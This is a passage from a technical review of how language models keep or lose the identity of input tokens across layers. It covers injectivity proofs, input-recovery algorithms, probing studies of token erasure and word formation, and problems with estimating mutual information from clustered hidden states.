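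If all this holds, the hidden state at "cat" determines the token, and the exact mutual information between the two is the same at every layer of a left-to-right model. The decline in Voita and colleagues' curve would then come from sorting the hidden states into 10,000 clusters. Even so, a model that separates two tokens by two millionths may not have retained the difference in any useful sense.

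Nikolaou and colleagues name some exceptions. If two tokens have exactly the same embedding, no later layer can distinguish them, though random initialization makes identical embeddings practically impossible. The proof also excludes activation functions that aren't smooth. The original 2017 design of Vaswani and colleagues uses one that replaces every negative number with zero. This function is constant over a whole region but not everywhere, which is impossible for a real-analytic function. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover models with that design, which Voita and colleagues started from. Von Strauss expects that a similar argument would work for such models but doesn't carry it out. Nikolaou and colleagues checked the activation functions of modern language models and found that they all qualify.

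### Looking for collisions in real models

A collision with probability zero in an ideal model could still occur on a computer that stores numbers with limited precision, so Nikolaou and colleagues searched for collisions directly. They took 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and a mixed collection called The Pile, and compared the last hidden states of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted two states as colliding if they were within 0.000001 of each other, and found no collisions at any layer of any model they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

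Von Strauss points out that hidden states get longer towards the top, and after correcting for this, he found roughly stable separation across layers. The growing distance is therefore not a sign that texts become easier to tell apart with depth. Most of these pairs also differ in many tokens. Two texts that end in the same word may start close together and move apart as the layers add context, which is unrelated to how well the last hidden state preserves its own token.

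Another search by Nikolaou and colleagues bears more directly on token identity, because many of the pairs it compared differ only in the last token, as "the cat" and "the dog" do. They took the ten texts whose last hidden states were closest to each other, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. By their count, they compared more than 343 billion pairs in each of two models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, and again found no collisions.

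Von Strauss's own search supports this. He ran up to 100,000 texts from film reviews and web pages through several Llama 3 and Qwen models, using 16-bit numbers, and found no two identical hidden states at any layer. There were still no collisions when he rounded the stored hidden states to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits, which leaves each number about 16 possible values, produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

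He also shows that rounding can't make two hidden states collide if it moves each of them by less than m/2, where m is the smallest distance between any two. Collisions at 4 bits are therefore consistent with the theorem, but they show that some differences between texts are small compared with the range of numbers in a layer. His rounding method probably exaggerates this, because it spaces the 16 values across the whole range, so a few very large numbers make the steps coarse for all the others. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they rounded the weights to 4 bits instead, which is a milder change because the hidden states can still take many values.

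Nikolaou and colleagues write that practical training pipelines guarantee injectivity, but von Strauss restricts the guarantee to an idealized process with real numbers and smooth updates. On an actual computer, weights can take only finitely many values, and a training step can turn two different sets of weights into the same set. In the toy network, a computer that kept only two decimals could round w to exactly 3.00 after about ten steps. Engineers also commonly cap the size of updates, which the proof doesn't allow for either.

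Von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 from scratch to test whether training moves a model towards collisions, tracking the distance between the hidden states of the most similar texts, relative to the length of those states. The value stayed near 0.2 throughout, with no systematic drift. This counts against a general collapse during training, but the texts again differed in many places, so training could bring the hidden states for "cat" and "dog" together after the same preceding words with little effect on this number.

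### Working the text back out

Injectivity guarantees that only the right text fits the hidden states, but it doesn't provide a way to find that text. Nikolaou and colleagues recover it one token at a time with an algorithm called SIPIT, which requires the model's weights and the hidden states of all positions at one layer. To recover "the cat", SIPIT runs the model on candidates for the first token until the result matches the first hidden state. Once it has found "the", it tries "the dog", "the cow" and so on until "the cat" matches the second. The number of trials is at most the number of positions times the size of the vocabulary.

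They tested the algorithm on 100 texts of 20 tokens each in GPT-2 Small and recovered every token. A tenth of the texts were random sequences, so the algorithm can't have succeeded by guessing words that suit the context. It uses gradients to decide which candidate tokens to try first, which cut the average recovery time to 28 seconds, from more than an hour when candidates were tried in random order. For longer texts, the time rose only slightly from the lowest layer to the highest.

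The algorithm also recovered all 50 ten-token texts in versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. It tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token, or roughly 60 candidates in Mistral and 270 in Llama.

The theorem implies that a text can in principle be recovered from its last hidden state alone, but none of the work above does this, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. Recovery in practice can fall far short. Badger's trained decoder got only 5% of the tokens right from a single vector of a next-token model.

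*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), an independent study of GPT-2 Small, used only hidden states from the last layer, where a left-to-right model should have the least use for its current token. At each position, the method first adjusts an artificial input vector until the model's hidden state approaches the target hidden state. It then runs the model on the real tokens closest to that vector and accepts the first that reproduces the target.

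The final check is necessary because an artificial vector can reproduce the hidden state well and still settle away from the right token. This is consistent with a more general result. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that, for many building blocks of modern networks, any given output almost always has some input that produces it. The injectivity theorem applies only to inputs made of real tokens.

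Słowikowski and Majewski recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token web texts without error, using up to 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, they recovered 97.5% of 200 texts. The extra steps contributed much of this improvement, although they attribute it to the larger number of candidates. In a separate comparison that kept the number of candidates at 2,000, exact recovery reached about 84% with 2,000 steps.

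The remaining failures don't appear to be collisions. On the first 100 of these web texts, SIPIT recovered everything, while the paper's own method recovered 73% with the smaller settings and 96% with the larger. Wrong tokens were also easy to detect. When the method chose all ten tokens correctly, the hidden states matched the targets almost to the limit of the computer's precision. When it made a mistake, the accumulated mismatch by the end of the text was about ten billion times larger.

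Most errors occurred on very common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of these tokens lie close together, so a small inaccuracy in the artificial vector leads to the wrong neighbour, while names, technical terms and digits are easier to separate. Because common tokens appear so often, they would top a list of errors even if every token were equally difficult, so the list alone overstates the difference in difficulty. But testing more neighbours corrected most of the errors, which fits their explanation.

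Recovering the input one token at a time depends on the model processing text from left to right. In a masked model or a translation encoder, the hidden state at "the" also depends on "cat", "sat" and everything after them, so nobody can identify the first token before knowing the rest. Słowikowski and Majewski note that the injectivity proof doesn't cover these models either, and they leave open whether the result holds for them.

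## The view that language models replace tokens with words

SIPIT and similar methods recover every token the same way, whether it is a whole word or a fragment. A third view of the fading tokens holds that the difference between words and fragments matters. Llama-2-7b, a left-to-right model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these fragments means "north" or "east", so the model can't work out the word's meaning from its parts and must have learned it for the whole sequence.

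In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) propose that language models learn an implicit vocabulary of multi-token items during training. It would include words of several tokens, names such as "Neil Young", and idioms such as "break a leg". In their view, token identity fades where the model has merged several tokens into one of these items. This should happen mostly at the item's last token, because a left-to-right model often can't identify the item earlier. After "Space", for example, the text could continue with "Needle" or "Station".

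### Probing for neighbouring tokens

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, which has a larger vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Each probe uses one hidden state to predict the token at a fixed distance from it: three, two or one positions earlier, at the same position, or one position later. At "astern" in "northeastern", the five probes should return "n", "ort", "he", "astern" and whatever token comes next. There are five probes for each of the 32 layers, five for the embeddings and five for the final output, or 170 per model. The training text was 428,000 tokens from the Pile.

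Feucht and colleagues first tested the probes on short factual statements that the model completed correctly, such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". For Llama-2-7b, there were 5,063 of these. At the last token of each name, the probes' accuracy for that token and the tokens before it drops steeply in the early layers. The other tokens in the statements show no such drop. In "Star Wars", for example, the drop appears at "Wars" but not at "Star". They call this drop erasure.

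They found the same early drop at 80,606 last tokens of multi-token words from 500 Wikipedia articles. They identified these words by splitting the text at spaces. This method would also count a short word with a comma attached as a multi-token word, so the sample probably includes some cases unrelated to merging. However, the pattern also appeared for names that a language-processing tool had marked in the same articles. Llama-3-8b gave similar results.

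A lack of names in the probes' training text probably doesn't explain why they did worse at names. If it did, accuracy should also drop at the first and middle tokens of names, but it declines much less there, if at all. At least half of the test sequences never occurred in the training text, whether they were names or not. At names that consist of a single token, the probes identified the preceding token almost 100% of the time, so the drop seems to require several tokens that the model can merge, and not just a name.

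On ordinary text, the change is more gradual. Across 273,000 new tokens from the Pile, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declines smoothly through the layers of Llama-2-7b, while accuracy for the next token rises. This resembles the 2019 curve for left-to-right models. The Pile result averages over all positions, including word endings, so sharp drops at some positions may contribute to the smooth decline.

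### Using erasure to find words

If merging leaves a trace, it should be possible to find a model's implicit vocabulary by searching for that trace. Feucht and colleagues devised an erasure score for any sequence of n tokens from position p to position q. It uses the drop in a probe's confidence between layers 1 and 9:

δ(t, i) = P₁(t, i) − P₉(t, i),

where P₁(t, i) is the probability that the layer-1 probe at position t assigns to the correct token at position t + i, and P₉(t, i) is the same for layer 9. The score is

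ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ w(t, i) δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n).

The sum covers every position t in the sequence and the two tokens before it (i = −1 and i = −2). The weight w is 1 if the token at t + i belongs to the sequence and −1 otherwise.

For "northeastern", this gives nine terms. One measures how much "astern" fades at its own position, and five measure how much earlier fragments fade from the hidden states of later ones, such as "he" from the hidden state at "astern". The other three concern the tokens before the word, and the score goes down if those fade too, because the word's boundary is then probably in the wrong place. If the probability drops by 0.6 in each of the first six terms and doesn't change in the other three, the score is 3.6/9 = 0.4.

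The score rises when tokens inside the sequence are erased, but also when the tokens before it become easier to identify. For a two-token sequence, only two of the five terms measure erasure inside it, so they can contribute at most 0.4. The two-token word "storm" scores 0.72 on Pile text, one of the highest values for Llama-2-7b, so more than 0.3 of its score must come from the tokens before it.

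Feucht and colleagues divided a text into items by scoring every possible sequence and repeatedly keeping the highest-scoring one that didn't overlap with those already kept. They then collected all multi-token sequences that occurred more than once. In 500 Wikipedia articles, this produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, including "Mediterranean", "Kuwait" and "North Dakota". Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, compared with about 30% on Pile text. The method found only 1.6% of the multi-token words and names in the Wikipedia articles.

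Only about 5% of the roughly 900 sequences extracted from Llama-3-8b were multi-token words or names. Some of the others, such as "gold medalists", are plausible units, but "order of the NK" is not. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model's larger vocabulary already contains many words as single tokens, so the implicit vocabulary consists of longer expressions. This is possible, but they acknowledge that nobody has an authoritative list of the sequences a model treats as units. The low percentage could also mean that the score works poorly for this model. The comparison between word endings and other tokens is therefore much better evidence for their view than the extracted vocabulary.

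### How fragments become a word

Erasure shows that a word's fragments become harder to identify, but it doesn't show that the whole word replaces them. Researchers call the merging of fragments into words detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) describes early evidence for it, including neurons that respond to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian".

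Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the hidden state at a word's last token represents the whole word. They prompted Llama-2-7b to repeat a word twice, but put this single vector in place of the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced all the original tokens for 64% of multi-token words. These layers are within the range where the linear probes of Feucht and colleagues lose the tokens, so for many words the model can still recover tokens that a linear probe can no longer read. Another 22.6% of the words could not be decoded from any layer, and Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent them as words.

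A second test shows replacement more directly. Kaplan and colleagues split words that are normally single tokens into fragments, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They looked for the input embedding that best matched the hidden state at the final fragment. At layer 15, this was the embedding of the original word in more than 80% of cases. The hidden state at "ts" thus comes to resemble "cats", a token that isn't in the input. A probe trained to identify the current token could easily fail at such a position, even though the hidden state still contains plenty of information about the text.

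Merging tokens into a word seems to take two steps. In two-token words, attention from the second token to the first is strong in the first two or three layers and then falls by up to 90%. The feed-forward networks then add vectors that match the whole word. When Kaplan and colleagues removed these vectors, which were added in about 5% of layers, the share of split words they could identify fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen vectors had little effect.

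Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced both steps by swapping parts of the computation between words. They split "poor" into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or". In Llama-2-7b, the first pair produces a hidden state in a late layer that is close to that of the intact word "poor", but the second pair's hidden state is not close to that of "error". They then ran the model on "err" and "or", replacing the second layer's attention output at "or" with the one from "po" and "or". Across 6,409 such pairs of words, this closed 53% of the gap to the other word's hidden state.

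For words that share their first fragment, such as "folder" and "food", exchanging the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while exchanging the feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention brings in information about the earlier fragment, and the feed-forward part combines it with the current one. The effect is also specific to fragments. Busigin and Pinter closed 50.8% of the gap when they exchanged attention outputs between split words, but only 6.2% on the same measure for ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat".

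Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families. Merging took one to five layers in models that encode relative positions by rotating queries and keys, and five to ten in those with a learned vector for each position. This explains why erasure could begin so early in the Llama models, which use rotation. But the method compares each word with a single-token version of it, so it can't test words that lack one, such as "northeastern". They also didn't measure how much information about the fragments disappears, only how well the word forms.

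The model keeps at least some information about individual tokens after it has formed words. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found some attention heads that copy whole words by attending to each word's last token, and others that copy text token by token. When they disabled 32 of the token-copying heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have repeated exactly. The same intervention made Llama-3-8b rewrite a Python loop as a shorter, equivalent expression.

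Many token-copying heads are in late layers, so at least some hidden states there must still contain the identity of their own token. But this may not apply to word endings. The main test of verbatim copying used random tokens, which don't form words, and the test with English words scored only the first token of each word. It is therefore unclear whether these heads could still copy an ending such as "astern" from its own position.

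*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) suggests that some information about a word's form remains in its last hidden state. It used token-copying heads to isolate part of that vector and found that arithmetic on this part works well for relationships such as "quick" to "quickly". Capturing these relationships is much less demanding than naming each fragment of a word, but the result is a reason not to take "erasure" too literally.

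### Neurons that subtract the current token

A token's identity could fade because other information obscures it or because part of the model removes it. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found signs of removal in OPT, a family of left-to-right models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They examined neurons in the feed-forward parts of these models. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the hidden state. Comparing this vector with the vocabulary shows which tokens it promotes and which ones it suppresses.

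Some neurons in the lower half of the models respond only to particular tokens. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis counted a neuron as a token detector if at most five tokens together caused at least 95% of its activations and each of them activated it at least 95% of the time. The largest model has 5,351 such neurons, most of which respond to variants of one word. One neuron, for example, responds to "weather" with or without a capital letter. Its vector points towards likely continuations such as "patterns" and "conditions", and away from "weather". More than 80% of the token detectors have vectors that point away from the tokens that activate them.

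This mechanism fits the objective view better than the word view. The detectors respond to their tokens regardless of the preceding text, and so regardless of whether the token completes a longer word. They also promote possible next tokens while suppressing the current one. In the largest model, the detectors in any one layer cover at most about 1,500 tokens, but the detectors in all layers together cover more than 10,000, because each layer covers mostly different tokens. Average accuracy could therefore decline gradually even if each token's identity faded within a layer or two.

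However, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis inferred removal from the direction of the vectors and did not disable the neurons to check whether the current token would then stay readable. The vectors may serve mainly to prevent repetition, since "weather" rarely follows "weather". The finding may also not carry over to the 2019 models. Like them, the 350-million-parameter model normalizes after each attention and feed-forward part, and it lacks the sparse, token-specific activations of the other models, which normalize before each part.

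Newer models seem to differ as well. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared what neurons detect with what they write in twelve models, including Llama-2-7B. A neuron that writes in the same direction it detects reinforces that information, while one that writes in the opposite direction removes it. In all twelve models, reinforcement dominates in the early and middle layers, with a shift towards removal in the last few.

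This makes it less likely that subtraction by individual neurons is the main cause of early erasure in Llama-2-7b. Kaplan and colleagues' account, in which the model adds a whole-word vector until it dominates the hidden state, fits the timing better. But Gerstner and Schütze examined only the weights, so they can't tell how much each neuron contributes on real text. A few removing neurons could still matter at word endings. Gerstner and Schütze also note that the token detectors in OPT may not count as removing neurons under their definition.

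### Where the objective and word views meet

The next-token objective is the same at every position, so by itself it gives no obvious reason for token identity to fade sharply at "astern" but slowly elsewhere. A supporter of the objective view could reply that the fragments stop being useful at the end of a word. At "he", the model needs the exact fragments so far to predict "astern". At "astern", the next token depends mostly on the meaning and grammar of "northeastern". This is reasonable, but it assumes that the model has already merged the fragments into a word. The objective may explain why the model can lose the fragments, while merging explains where and how early it loses them.

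But merging can't explain the whole decline. In the 2019 left-to-right model, even complete words such as "is" and "was" became harder to tell apart. The gradual decline on ordinary Pile text also fits the objective view.

Masked models could help distinguish the two explanations. They too could benefit from merging "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" into a word, but they are also trained to predict each fragment at its own position. If erasure at word endings also appeared in their middle layers, merging would be the more likely cause. The experiments on erasure and merging described here all used left-to-right models.

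## Whether identity is lost or only harder to read

Voita and colleagues found that information about the input token fell from layer to layer in a left-to-right model, while Nikolaou and colleagues recovered whole texts exactly from the hidden states of such models. Both results can be right because the methods differ in how small a difference between vectors they can detect. Clusters and nearest neighbours reveal a token's identity only if it accounts for much of the distance between vectors, but running the model on candidate tokens can identify the right one from a far smaller difference.

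### Five measures on one example

Suppose a position holds "cat" or "dog" with equal probability, so the word carries 1 bit. Each hidden state has 101 coordinates. One of them, the identity coordinate, is 0.1 for "cat" and −0.1 for "dog". The other 100 depend only on the context and vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The hidden state still contains the full bit, because the sign of the identity coordinate determines the word.

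Distances between these vectors barely reflect the word. For two occurrences in unrelated contexts, each context coordinate adds 2 to the squared distance on average, for a total of about 200, give or take 28. If the words differ, the identity coordinate adds 0.2², or 0.04. K-means with a few clusters therefore groups the vectors by context. Each cluster contains about as many occurrences of "cat" as of "dog", so the estimated mutual information is about 0 bits. In the neighbour test, about half the neighbours match, as expected by chance.

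A linear probe can weight some coordinates more than others. With a weight of 1 on the identity coordinate and 0 on the rest, it is always right. In practice, training may leave small weights on the context coordinates. If each of these is 0.005, the noise has a standard deviation of √100 × 0.005 = 0.05 against a signal of 0.1, and the probe is right 97.7% of the time. With weights of 0.02, it is right only 69% of the time. A poorly trained probe could therefore make the word seem to fade when a well-trained one would still identify it nearly every time.

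The learned map with lookup, which Brunner and colleagues applied to BERT, performs as well as the probe here because both can isolate the identity coordinate.

Recovery by running the model differs because it uses the preceding text. Someone who knows that text can compute the hidden states for "cat" and "dog" in the same context. The 100 context coordinates are then identical, so the two states differ only by the gap of 0.2. With enough numerical precision, even a gap of a millionth would distinguish them.

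The table compares this case with two variations. In one, the context coordinates vary much less. In the other, the context also shifts the identity coordinate, by the same amount for both words.

| Measure | Context coordinates vary by 0.01 | Context coordinates vary by 1 | Identity coordinate also varies by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information from a few clusters | 1 bit | About 0 bits | About 0 bits |
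| Neighbours with the same word | All | About half | About half |
| Linear probe | Always right | Nearly always right | Right 54% of the time |
| Learned map with lookup | Always right | Nearly always right | Right 54% of the time |
| Running the model | Always right | Always right | Always right |

If the first two columns were successive layers, the cluster estimate would fall from 1 bit to about 0 even though the identity coordinate stayed the same. A layer that only adds context can therefore lower the estimate.

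In the last column, the vector alone carries less than 0.01 bits about the word if nothing else in it reveals how the context shifted the identity coordinate. An observer who also has the preceding text can recover the full bit. Because real texts consist of finitely many tokens, the injectivity theorem implies that even the vector alone would determine the word in a left-to-right model. But recovering the word this way could require distinguishing between an astronomical number of possible texts.

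Real left-to-right models don't fit the middle column neatly, because linear probes lose accuracy in them too. Feucht and colleagues saw this on ordinary text in Llama-2-7b. The token becomes a small part of the vector and also gets harder to extract with a fixed set of weights. This doesn't amount to losing the token's identity, because Kaplan and colleagues got the same model to spell out most multi-token words from single hidden states in layers where the probes do badly.

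### What clustered mutual information tracks

Researchers had already met the estimation problem in much smaller networks, and *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) reproduced it with a single neuron. The neuron multiplies its input by a weight and applies tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Different inputs always give different outputs, so the neuron loses no information. Saxe and colleagues sorted the outputs into 30 bins of equal width and calculated the mutual information between bin and input. As the weight grows, this estimate rises at first, then drops to about 1 bit because nearly all the outputs crowd into the two outermost bins.

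With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the estimate only rises. During training of whole networks, the estimated information about the input also fell for a period with tanh but not with ReLU.

Saxe and colleagues explain that binning acts like noise added after the network has done its calculation. The network itself contains no such noise, so the researcher chooses how much to add. They give examples of linear networks that compute the same function but get different estimates, so the estimate can't be used to compare networks. K-means avoids part of this problem because doubling every number in a layer leaves the clusters unchanged, but stretching a single direction does change them. If we multiplied the identity coordinate in the example by 1,000, two clusters would be enough to find the full bit, even though the multiplication adds no information.

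*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) shows that changes in binned estimates of mutual information during training follow how tightly a layer's vectors cluster. If a network is deterministic, has a finite set of possible inputs and uses a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, almost every choice of weights gives each input its own vector. The true mutual information between input and layer is then constant. In a small network with 4,096 equally likely inputs, the binned estimates approached this true value, log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits, as the bins shrank. With wider bins, the estimates rose and fell during training as the clustering changed.

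They added Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron, in training and in use, so that the amount of information about the input could actually change. The noise erases small differences between vectors. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that this noise is part of the network, whereas earlier studies added it only for the measurement. In the noisy networks, information about the input fell when the vectors for inputs of the same class drew together. Constraining the weight matrices to stay close to orthonormal prevented tight clusters from forming and nearly all of the information loss. The constrained network classified 98% of test inputs correctly, compared with 97% for the unconstrained one, so good performance did not require compression.

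The number of dimensions also matters. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, Goldfeld and colleagues sorted each neuron's output into just two bins. The estimate stayed close to its maximum for 10,000 images at every layer and throughout training, because even two bins per neuron produced enough combinations to give nearly every image its own. Yet the vectors for images of the same digit were closer together in the upper layers. The same hidden states can look lossless or compressed, depending on how coarsely one sorts them.

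Some reports of compression may still be real. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) finds compression using estimators that adapt to the network, and stresses that noise assumptions must stay consistent between measurements. But Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen confirmed that different ways of binning can support or contradict the same claim about compression.

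#### What this means for the 2019 curves

The argument about deterministic networks concerns whole inputs and whole layers, so it doesn't directly apply to a single token. The hidden state at "cat" depends on all the available text, and two texts with different words at that position could in principle produce the same state there. The injectivity theorem rules this out for left-to-right models, but no comparable result covers masked models or translation encoders. Part of the measured decline at a position in those models could therefore be a real loss there.

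Voita and colleagues caution that mutual information is hard to estimate from finite samples in many dimensions, but sampling error probably did not create the decline. Their 1,000 tokens and 10,000 clusters allow 10 million combinations, twice the number of occurrences. With so few occurrences per combination, chance makes clusters look more informative than they are, and the effect is largest where tokens are thoroughly mixed. Sampling error would therefore tend to make the decline look smaller than it is.

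More text would reduce this error, but it would not answer Goldfeld and colleagues' objection, because k-means and the neighbour test both depend on distance. The agreement between these methods makes it very likely that tokens become more mixed in hidden-state space, but not that information about them disappears.

The mixing is still a substantial finding, because it differed between the three objectives. In Goldfeld and colleagues' experiments on small networks, inputs with the same label moved together. This suggests that in a left-to-right model, states with similar continuations would move together and mix their current tokens. Saxe and colleagues reject compression as a general law, but even they found that networks compress the irrelevant part of an input when it is separate from the relevant part. The curves are therefore good evidence about which differences dominate a hidden state,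 but weak evidence about which differences have been lost.

### The limits of injectivity as evidence

Injectivity has the opposite weakness, because any difference between two representations satisfies it, however small. It also holds at every layer, with or without training, so it can't explain why input tokens are easier to recover after training on one objective than on another.

Nikolaou and colleagues infer that when a probe fails, the information is not missing. This is right in the exact sense for left-to-right models, but the next layer may not be able to use the information. Attention computes its queries, keys and values as linear functions of the normalized hidden state, so a difference that no linear probe can find is also hard for attention to use directly. Recovering tokens by running the model doesn't test whether the next layer can use the information, because this method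 relies on a known context and thousands of comparisons.

Their robustness theorem comes closer to a graded measure. It guarantees that SIPIT still succeeds if the error in each hidden state is less than half the shortest distance between the states of any two tokens after the same text. In the example, that limit is 0.1. If the states for "cat" and "dog" were closer together, the limit would be lower, even if the model remained injective. But the limit is an absolute distance, which is hard to compare between layers.

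Raw distances grow with depth largely because the hidden-state vectors get longer. To correct for this, von Strauss measured the distance from each text to its nearest neighbour, found the value below which the closest 1% fell, and divided it by the average length of the vectors. At full precision, he found pairs within 0.01 of each other only in the early layers, where the vectors are shortest.

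Another result from Nikolaou and colleagues is evidence against using raw distance to measure preserved information. When they rounded the weights of Phi-4-mini, a small language model from Microsoft, to 4 bits, the shortest distance at the last layer rose from 8.8 to 18.4. They reasonably take this as a sign that rounding leaves the separation intact. But coarser weights are unlikely to have made the model preserve its input twice as well, so the increase more plausibly reflects a change of scale.

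Von Strauss also divided the distance between two hidden states by the number of tokens in which the texts differ. This ratio shrinks for longer texts, which he interprets as a tendency to contract. But two randomly chosen texts differ at nearly every position, so the divisor grows with their length, and the ratio would shrink even if the hidden states stayed equally far apart. The ratio also doesn't isolate the effect of changing a single token, such as "cat" to "dog". Von Strauss leaves a comparison with untrained transformers to future work. Without that comparison, we can't tell from stable distances what training preserves.

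### A fair comparison between layers

A better test would compare the effect of a token with the variation caused by its context. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, makes this comparison for whole prompts. Xiang puts two different prompts before the same continuation and records the difference between the hidden states at each later point. Xiang then averages this difference over many continuations to get the part that does not depend on the continuation. The signal is the squared size of that average, and the noise is the variance of the hidden states across continuations. Both are in units of each coordinate's own standard deviation.

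We could adapt this to token identity by swapping "cat" for "dog" in many sentences and comparing the hidden states at that position. In the example, the average difference is 0.2 in both of the last two columns of the table. This difference is easy to see when the identity coordinate depends only on the word, but variation from context hides it when the context moves that coordinate by 1. We therefore can't conclude from a small difference that the word's identity has been lost, or from a stable one that it is still readable.

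Xiang's graded measure also shows that training speeds up forgetting, whereas the injectivity theorem does not distinguish between trained and untrained models. The difference shrinks roughly as t^−α with distance t from the prompt. Beyond the first layers, α is about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones with the same architecture. At α = 0.6, a quarter of the difference remains after ten times as much text, compared with almost half at α = 0.35. These results come from a single recent paper about earlier prompts, and a token at its own position may behave differently.

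Xiang's signal is an average over all coordinates, so it could understate a word that occupies only one of them. A linear probe avoids this, but each layer needs the same type of probe with the same amount of training, since the leftover weights in the example lowered accuracy from 97.7% to 69%. Each layer must also use the same vocabulary, which must include close competitors, unlike the single-sentence candidates in Brunner and colleagues' lookup.

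The noise should be a fixed fraction of the typical spread of each layer's coordinates. In the middle column of the table, that spread is 1. An ideal probe is right 97.7% of the time with noise of 0.05 on every coordinate, 84% with noise of 0.1, and 54% with noise of 1. These accuracies also give lower bounds on the information in the noisy vector of 0.84 bits, 0.37 bits and almost zero. Saxe and colleagues point out that the choice of noise level is partly arbitrary, so a single level would not be enough.

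Running this test on all three models and on an untrained one could distinguish two explanations for a falling curve. If accuracy stays high without noise but drops faster in the upper layers as noise is added, the token's identity has become a smaller part of the hidden state but is still readable. If accuracy falls even without noise, a linear probe can no longer extract the identity reliably. In a left-to-right model, running candidate tokens through the network with the known context could then show how much their hidden states still differ.

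## Whether masked models rebuild the token from its context

In the masked model of Voita and colleagues, information about the input token declines through the lower layers and returns in the top two. This return is as hard to interpret as the decline. The model may lose the token's identity and then infer it again from the surrounding words. Or the identity may stay in the network throughout, at the token's own position or copied to others, and the top layers may only make it readable again.

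The sentence "the cat is on the mat" shows how these explanations differ. The other words suggest a verb such as "is" or "was" but give little reason to prefer either. A model that had lost "is" would have to guess between the two, while a model that had kept it could identify it every time.

### What the 80/10/10 scheme rewards

In masked training, Devlin and colleagues select 15% of tokens for prediction. They replace 80% of these with a mask and 10% with a random token, and leave 10% unchanged. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the model is therefore trained to predict 150, of which 120 are masked, 15 are replaced with random tokens and 15 are unchanged. Voita and colleagues use the same corruption scheme for their masked model.

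Devlin and colleagues chose this mixture because the mask symbol doesn't appear when people later adapt the model to other tasks. In their example, "my dog is hairy", training may replace "hairy" with a mask or with "apple", or leave it alone. They included the unchanged tokens to bias the hidden state towards the word that is there. The input doesn't mark which visible tokens are random or which have a label, so the model has to combine every token with its context.

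We can work out the best prediction for a visible token that has a label. Let q be the probability that the context alone gives to this token, and V the size of the vocabulary. Let a be the share of tokens that have a label but stay unchanged, and b the share that training replaces at random. If the random tokens come evenly from the whole vocabulary, the probability that the visible token is the right answer is approximately

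r = aq / (aq + b/V).

Under the 80/10/10 scheme, a and b are equal and cancel out. The scheme rewards copying the visible token unless the context makes it implausible. Suppose the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens and the context gives "cat" a probability of 1% in "the cat sat on the mat". Then r is 99.7%, so the model should output "cat" with near certainty, even though the context alone makes it unlikely. If the context gives "apple" a probability of one in a million in "my dog is apple", r is only 3%, so the model should mostly ignore the visible word and infer the original from the context.

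### Where the token is missing or wrong

Voita and colleagues directly tested whether the model infers the original token at positions where a random token had replaced it. They kept only cases in which both tokens were among the 1,000 most frequent. If "from" replaces "sat", for example, the embedding at that position contains information about "from" and none about "sat". Information about the replacement fell from layer to layer, while information about the original rose, and that information can only have come from the context.

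The masked positions in their map of "is", "are", "was" and "were" support the same conclusion. All masks have the same embedding, so their hidden states can group by word in higher layers only because their contexts differ.

Both results come from positions where copying would give the wrong answer, and they show that masked models infer the token there. A model could do this and still copy the token everywhere else, as it should according to the formula. The main curve can't rule this out. The input token and the label are the same on intact text, so information about the token could rise whether the model copies it or infers it.

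### Rare tokens and neighbouring words

The masked model's upper layers change rare tokens more than frequent ones, and this finding is more informative about intact text. Voita and colleagues measured the changes with canonical correlation analysis, which is unaffected by linear transformations. The measure would show no change if the upper layers only rotated or stretched the hidden states to make tokens readable. The layers must therefore do more than this, and the effect is largest for rare tokens.

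Rebuilding the token would explain this, but so would comparing the visible token with its context. When the context gives a word a probability of only 1 in 30,000, r is 50%, and the model has to resolve a conflict between the word and its context that hardly exists for a common word. Removing contextual information could also change the hidden states without adding information about the token.

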